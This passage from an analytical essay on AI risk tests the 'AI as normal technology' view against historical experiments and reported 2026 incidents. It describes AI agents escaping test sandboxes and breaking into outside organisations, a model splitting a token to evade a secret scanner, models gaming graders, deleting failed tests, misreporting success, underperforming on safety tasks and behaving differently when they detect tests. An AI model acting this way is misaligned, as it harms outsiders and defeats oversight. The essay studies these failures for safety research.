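Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed modern version of claim A in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They write that the benefits and risks of AI arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If they are right, a model still in training or testing poses little danger to the public, however capable it is.

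Part of their argument is that even if researchers invent a better method suddenly, companies still have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Electric power had little effect on productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit from it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of games against itself to play better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much driving could be expanded in each round.

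The other part distinguishes capability from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. A very capable system has little power if it can't reach bank accounts, machines or networks. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that capable systems will gain power, so they try to give them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining power, by giving each one only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

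Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the most likely course of events, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. They also mention that an agent might escape from an obscure company and copy itself. They class this as misalignment and regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to find out. Their more recent essays apply the same framework to new cases. One from June 2026 treats coding agents as another normal technology and argues that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't.

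The argument works best when a system has only the power people have chosen to give it, and is weaker if the system can take more power or if an experiment could do great harm even when the system isn't widely used.

### Experiments that endangered outsiders

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues working on the atomic bomb that an explosion might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread around the world. This would have happened at the first test, before the bomb was used as a weapon.

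Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think a bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a report dated a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Konopinski and colleagues made deliberately generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei would react, then compared gains with losses over a range of temperatures. Losses were greater throughout that range. The margin was smallest at about a hundred billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated a large enough volume of air to that temperature. The comparison also left out another way the air would lose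 energy, which made the margin wider still.

The physicists were right, and the real risk was zero. But the safety of everyone on Earth had depended on a calculation, and Konopinski and colleagues said that more work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking.

Another thermonuclear calculation went wrong nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons hitting lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons split lithium-7 into helium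 and tritium and release another neutron. The extra tritium added to the fusion, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium.

Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders on Rongelap and nearby atolls, and 28 American servicemen. The Navy took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, and many of the children there later developed thyroid tumours. The fallout also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the official danger zone. All of them became ill, and the radio operator died that September.

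The influenza of 1977 may be an example from outside the military, or at least outside weapons research. A strain of H1N1 flu that had disappeared from people in 1957 turned up in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Most of the patients were under about 26, because older people had already been exposed to the virus. Flu viruses mutate constantly, yet this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which suggests it may have been stored frozen in the intervening years.

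Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence on the virus's origin in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015). They judged a natural origin unlikely but couldn't say for certain whether the virus came from a laboratory accident, a live-vaccine trial or, less plausibly, a weapon. The virologist Peter Palese had earlier reported that a Chinese colleague believed researchers had deliberately exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus in a vaccine trial. A commonly quoted but very rough estimate is that the pandemic killed around 700,000 people. If a trial did cause it, an experiment on a few thousand people spread the virus to much of the world while the vaccine was still in development.

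Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object to some of these comparisons. They argue that nuclear power is a better analogy than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI, because nuclear power accidents mostly harm people nearby. A bomb is also built to release enormous energy, and a virus copies itself. So these cases are relevant to AI only if a model being tested can affect people far from the laboratory.

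### When the reason for feeling safe is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered how much to trust a calculation like the one about the atmosphere in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a safety argument concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. That figure is only the risk if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

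P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if this argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the risk that the experts calculated. Checking their arithmetic to more decimal places would make no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake. The mistake could be in the physical theory, in the calculation, or in the model that applies the theory to the experiment, as it was when the designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction.

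Even when the argument for an experiment's safety is flawed, the experiment is usually safe for another reason, so P(*X* given not *A*) is often tiny too. Independent arguments also reduce the risk a great deal. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in this example falls to about two in a billion. The physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider had a stronger case because they could point to dense stars as well as to the Earth.

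Companies often justify testing an AI's dangerous abilities by arguing that nothing the model does inside a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the outside, can hurt anyone. This is almost certainly true if the sandbox is sealed, so most of the risk comes from the chance that it isn't. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that their sandboxes had not been sealed.

| Tests run by | What was under test | Known harm to outsiders | Time until the testers found out |
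|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly an unreleased research model | Break-in at Hugging Face, with credentials and private data taken | 9 days |
| Anthropic | Three Claude models | Break-ins at three organisations | Up to about 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several companies' models | None | Up to 3 days |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company didn't know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

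OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. It was supposed to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. It had been trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things. A smaller part of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a version with more safeguards.

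Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They used a shared software store inside OpenAI as a message board, found a way onto the internet, and collected login credentials that people had left exposed there.

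Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

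The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but went ahead anyway. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got it as well. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

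Hugging Face bore most of the harm to outsiders. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They went from a foothold in one place to high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents also used accounts or computers belonging to customers of at least two other services.

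Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real threats from routine alerts, caught the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they had first run commands there. OpenAI found out on 20 July, nine days after the first commands, and partly by accident. An alert on 19 July had led its staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research computers. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company the next day. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. OpenAI needed several more days to shut down every copy of the model involved.

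OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. The OpenAI technical report traces the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May. The next day, another agent in that experiment used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file it needed, so the agents affected outsiders in a small way while OpenAI was still training a model. In late May an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led investigators to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)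 concluded from the same report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Parts of this account rest on OpenAI's word. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any important removals. They didn't examine the events of May or OpenAI's response to the attack. The central facts are still well supported, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues had the message board's contents.

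The investigators also found that a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, but they don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest. OpenAI took its own containment measures a week after the attack was over.

### Two more tests that reached real people

After reading OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which the model had broken into real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes these runs.

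All six were exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests, the sandbox was connected to the internet from the start, so the models didn't have to break out of it.

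In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the firm's systems. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

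The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 realised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, taking the date, 2026, as evidence. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model behaved best, but warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

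The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, so without the attack on Hugging Face these break-ins might have stayed hidden for longer.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked while mistaken about where they were. The distinction makes little difference to the organisations whose systems Claude entered. Anthropic's description is reasonable for most of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model continued after recognising that a system was real, although in two runs it convinced itself that the real company must be part of the exercise.

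The third case came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for danger. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models (AISI, 2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took unapproved actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. There were 19 of these actions, and Cyber Daily reported that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

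In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but someone spotted the attempt. According to the Institute's technical paper, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, none of the attempts succeeded, and the Institute knew of no real-world harm. The Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Institute still called this "a serious security incident".

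The incident rates, 6 runs in 141,006 for Anthropic and 10 in 122 for the Institute, can't be compared directly. Anthropic counted break-ins across a huge collection of tests, while the Institute counted every unapproved action, including failed attempts, in one exercise. Neither figure measures how often a model would take such actions in ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards and asked the models to attack something.

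### How much this counts against claim A

The 2026 incidents weaken the comparison between an AI in the laboratory and an early motor car. A developer can run tens of thousands of copies of a model before it has any customers, and one mistake may be enough to give those copies access to the public internet. Development can therefore harm outsiders before release, as it did at Hugging Face.

If we counted tests with real computers as a kind of deployment, the claim that harm begins with deployment would be true, but it would no longer follow that tinkering before release is safe.

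The distinction between capability and power also needs adjusting. OpenAI's agents got administrator access to Hugging Face's servers because they were good at finding weaknesses in software, not because anyone gave it to them. For this skill, capability turned into power within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained to maximise a single score over long tasks to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. OpenAI's agents were ineffective, in that they risked a great deal for a score they could already have had, but they still did harm.

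But the incidents also support much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want several layers of protection, most of them outside the model, and outside defences did much to contain these incidents. Hugging Face detected and expelled its intruders, and the public software registry's own security system removed Claude's package. OpenAI had given many agents the same shared credential, which goes against the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's advice to limit each system to the access it needs. Someone who sees AI as normal technology could call all this an ordinary engineering failure with ordinary remedies, and both companies did respond by tightening isolation and monitoring and pausing some of their work.

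Claim A in its general form, that most of the harm comes after mass application, also still holds. The known damage was stolen credentials and data, and a lot of work for security staff. Companies can recover from this by replacing credentials and rebuilding servers. Ordinary use of AI by hundreds of millions of people could easily do more damage in a year, even without any break-ins.

None of the incidents came close to civilisation-wide harm, and they provide little direct evidence for claim B. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing mark, Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and the Institute's agents failed at everything they tried against outsiders. An argument from these events to an irrecoverable failure has to assume that later models will be much more capable, that they will have a reason to keep what they take, and that defenders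 won't keep up. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which fairly describes what its agents could do, but breaking in to cheat on a test is far from attempting to take over.

People eventually noticed and contained each of these incidents, which is good news, but the list would leave out any incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's break-ins, for example, went unnoticed for three months.

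## Are the faults of today's AI seen and fixed?

AI errors have so far been survivable, which meets the first of the five conditions for learning from mistakes. The other four depend on whether developers notice a model's faults, and whether their repairs last and still work on the next model.

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. It praised bad ideas, fed users' anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI soon explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the part of the score that kept flattery in check.

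OpenAI's automatic tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' concerns. The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy to its release tests.

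This is close to the best case for trial and error. Ordinary users could see the fault, and the company could trace it to a recent change and still had the old version. Even so, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many of them encountered the fault in those few days. The fault was also easy to see because the flattery was so exaggerated. Users might have kept giving good ratings to milder flattery that they enjoyed.

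### A model taken out of use and put back

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes faults that were harder to fix. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At first, OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. Even there, the model did things that the company's tests had not caught.

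One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, an office chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up when they were blocked. This model kept trying for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox, and published its entry. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry but could not undo the leak, because other contestants had already seen the new method. Six successive record-setting entries cited it. The leak seems to have done no harm.

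In another task the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, but a scanner blocked it because its code contained a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanned code never contained the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time would have missed the plan. The model openly stated, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it wanted to get round the scanner.

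OpenAI paused the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which it had been bad at. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. When OpenAI re-ran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

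The misses are more worrying than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model explored the user's other computers and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI did not say how many bad actions the safeguards caught, and re-running known failures can't show how the model will behave in new situations.

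OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it learned that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face. The test ran without some safeguards, so the break-in doesn't show that the repair had failed. But OpenAI already knew that a persistent model would look for a way out of its sandbox, and it had not made the test's sandbox secure.

In both GPT-4o and the long-running model, use revealed a fault that tests had missed. OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment. It does support that approach, provided that new faults first appear in something as minor as a contest entry.

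### Do repairs carry over to the next model?

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reports 72% compliance with it for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Compliance clearly improved up to GPT-5 and changed little after it.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said that models from every leading company become more aligned with each iteration, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. He has also said that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models were mostly well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones.

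The startup Gray Swan, an outside tester, measured reward hacking, or cheating for a high score, and found large differences between companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, a UA.News article that draws on a TechCrunch report, gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, made by Google DeepMind, had a rate of 62.8%, and Grok 4.7, made by SpaceXAI, had one of 50.9%. If the low figures are real, developers can largely fix this fault, but a fix at one company doesn't protect another company's customers.

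Faults also persist in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete.

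Some fixes weaken in new models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. They were also worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, and OpenAI had to adjust what they would refuse. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that developers are falling behind, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. The scores show little progress, though they aren't enough to prove him right.

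AI may take over some of the repair work. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. Somebody has to identify a failure before it can be a target, so such help speeds up repairs more than discovery. It also depends on the AI doing the work properly.

OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items described as safety research and about 16% of those described as capabilities research, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Instructing it to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged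 the behaviour, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown it.

OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. If so, an earlier fix may have caused the behavior, since developers train models to avoid both dangerous work and needless refusals. Whatever the cause, a model that quietly does worse work on safety would undermine the hope that AI will speed up safety research more than it speeds up everything else.

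Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes the company's large training runs as experiments. He says the results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed more faults, including models that made up information. It said it didn't think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

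### Removing a fault or only its signs

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines how a long series of successful repairs could end badly. In his story, companies find that their AIs sometimes fake research data or steal money. They train the AIs not to, and the incidents become rare. One person shows a colleague a chart of the falling numbers and concludes that a big enough model would never cause an incident. The colleague replies that the AIs may just have become better at not getting caught.

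Both readings fit the chart because training penalizes the stealing that people discover. A model can avoid the penalty by not stealing, or by stealing only when discovery is unlikely. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests but turned out to have run a sophisticated doping programme. The AI improves the number that people look at, as did the developers who silenced error messages to earn a bonus.

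In symbols, the rate of incidents that people observe is

*o* = *c* × *v*,

where *c* is how often the model really misbehaves and *v* is the chance that people notice. Suppose *o* falls from 5% to 0.5% after training. If *v* stayed at 50%, real misbehaviour fell from 10% to 1%. If *c* stayed at 10%, nothing improved except the model's concealment, and *v* fell from 50% to 5%. The developer sees the same numbers in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs an estimate of *v* from a method that played no part in the training, such as a new kind of audit or a look inside the network.

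Karnofsky mentions a third possibility, that the model learns to calculate when it might get caught and behaves well only then. Such a model could be useful if companies audited its real work often enough. But it might still turn on people once they could no longer control it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king whose elder daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, then turned on him. Yudkowsky has the same worry about testing an AI that is still too weak to overpower people.

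He thinks his argument is not "anywhere near watertight", and that training might work as intended, especially if developers avoid mistakes in what they reward. The outcome could depend on the details of the training.

Researchers at OpenAI have found a way to measure part of the problem: how far a model aims at its score rather than at what people want. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which automatic graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in code, and EU law requires ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents in which these were reversed. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions minus how often the second does. For example, if the first used them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed neither the grader nor the law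 would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the law over the grader would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This is direct evidence that such training can strengthen a motive for gaming the score, though a preference about loops is harmless and siding with a grader isn't the same as deceiving anyone.

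In 2022 Paul Christiano expected people to learn a great deal from weaker models, and by 2026 he was alarmed by what people were learning from them. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and until 2026 was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano, speaking for himself, described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people would be powerless to stop them. He called the existing fixes promising but partial. According to the host's summary of the lectures, models trained for high scores increasingly cheat, and penalising them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

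Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built advanced AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because people won't take the very fastest route, but still thought it was exceptionally high. He said that any such number is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or comparable set of past cases supports one, and that another person might say 10% or 90%. His estimate carries some weight because he knows the field and has often argued against more extreme pessimists. But it is his interpretation of incidents and experiments that others can also examine, so it shouldn't count as additional evidence.

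### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when people are watching can easily lower *v*. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to stop models from scheming (covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) by training them to reason about written rules before acting. Deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

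Apollo Research also saw models do the wrong thing after correctly guessing what a test was for, so awareness doesn't always produce good behaviour. It did not think those models were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) expect greater awareness to create new dangers, such as future models getting round oversight inside a company. They want to study this awareness while current models still make that possible.

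Anthropic has tried to measure models' unspoken awareness that they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automatic audit. A judge then scores how strongly the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

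OpenAI found that models' awareness of being tested can make them look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

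Success depended on what the model guessed the test was for. It succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which it guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will deliberately ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their results substantially in opposite directions.

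The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and results from six models from one company can't show what happens elsewhere. In another small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an artificial situation that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a test of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

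Fable 5.2 at first seemed remarkably honest on peralice's wider set of tests, with almost no cheating in most of them. But a closer look showed that in some runs it had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited a weak scoring system on a task that wasn't designed as a trap. Peralice concluded that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, this is the pattern Karnofsky warned about, and a good reason not to take the low rates in Gray Swan's tests at face value.

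In December 2026 OpenAI described its methods in *How we measure alignment*. According to Infobae, the company acknowledged that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so a test that seemed realistic to one may look artificial to the next. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use the results of such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and whether to release it.

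Developers can make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI warned that a model may still notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool results. The company also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for faults. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records without telling the user. The audits show that developers can still find serious faults when they look hard, but the audits can't show how many remain.

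### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

If a repair hides faults until a model is more capable, people might have been better off without it. Three philosophers took this thought as far as it would go. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall and will only let her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be wrong. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

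- a safety failure is certain to happen, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people;
- the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be;
- safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure;
- people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They ask which premise to reject. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because that doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later. OpenAI's safeguards for its long-running model are closer to chalk, because they let the model go back to work.

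Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that doing damage takes much less precision than preventing it. Even if AI helps equally with attack and defense, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever reach zero, but they don't make failure certain, and people could also stop building more powerful AI.

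The argument doesn't need certainty, though. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI fails early and kills 20,000 people. With the measure, there is a chance *s* that AI never fails, but if it does fail, it kills 2 million. The expected number of deaths with the measure is then (1 − *s*) × 2 million. Because the later failure kills 100 times as many people, the measure reduces expected deaths only if *s* is more than 99%.

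But this comparison counts only the deaths from the first failure. If developers continued without learning anything, the failure that killed 2 million would still happen, and withholding the safety measure would only have added 20,000 deaths. So the second premise is plausible only if an early disaster stops development or people learn from it how to avoid a later one. After the break-ins of 2026, companies tightened their security and paused some work, and OpenAI then released more capable models. Those failures were far smaller than the ones in the argument, but people learned something from them without stopping development.

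Cappelen and colleagues consider this kind of reply. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first attack to succeed will be a bigger one, but anyone should still save it. They answer that nobody can be sure a later AI disaster will happen regardless, and that an early one might prompt precautions. A safe record might also attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner. They concede that the overall effect is complicated, which leaves the second premise unproven.

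Others would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues worry that such measures could change how powerful an AI is when it fails, even if the average power at failure stays the same. If damage grows as the square of an AI's power, a failure at level 5 does 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure at level 2 or level 8 has an expected damage of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. They allow that some measures both make failures less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slipped.

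The third premise is the easiest to reject as a general claim, because some safety measures make failures appear earlier. A good audit exposes a fault while the model is weak, and a monitor that can stop a task gives people a way to intervene. The premise applies best when training suppresses small, visible faults without removing their cause, because the first failure anyone notices will then come from a more capable model.

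## Can safety be designed in before an AI is built?

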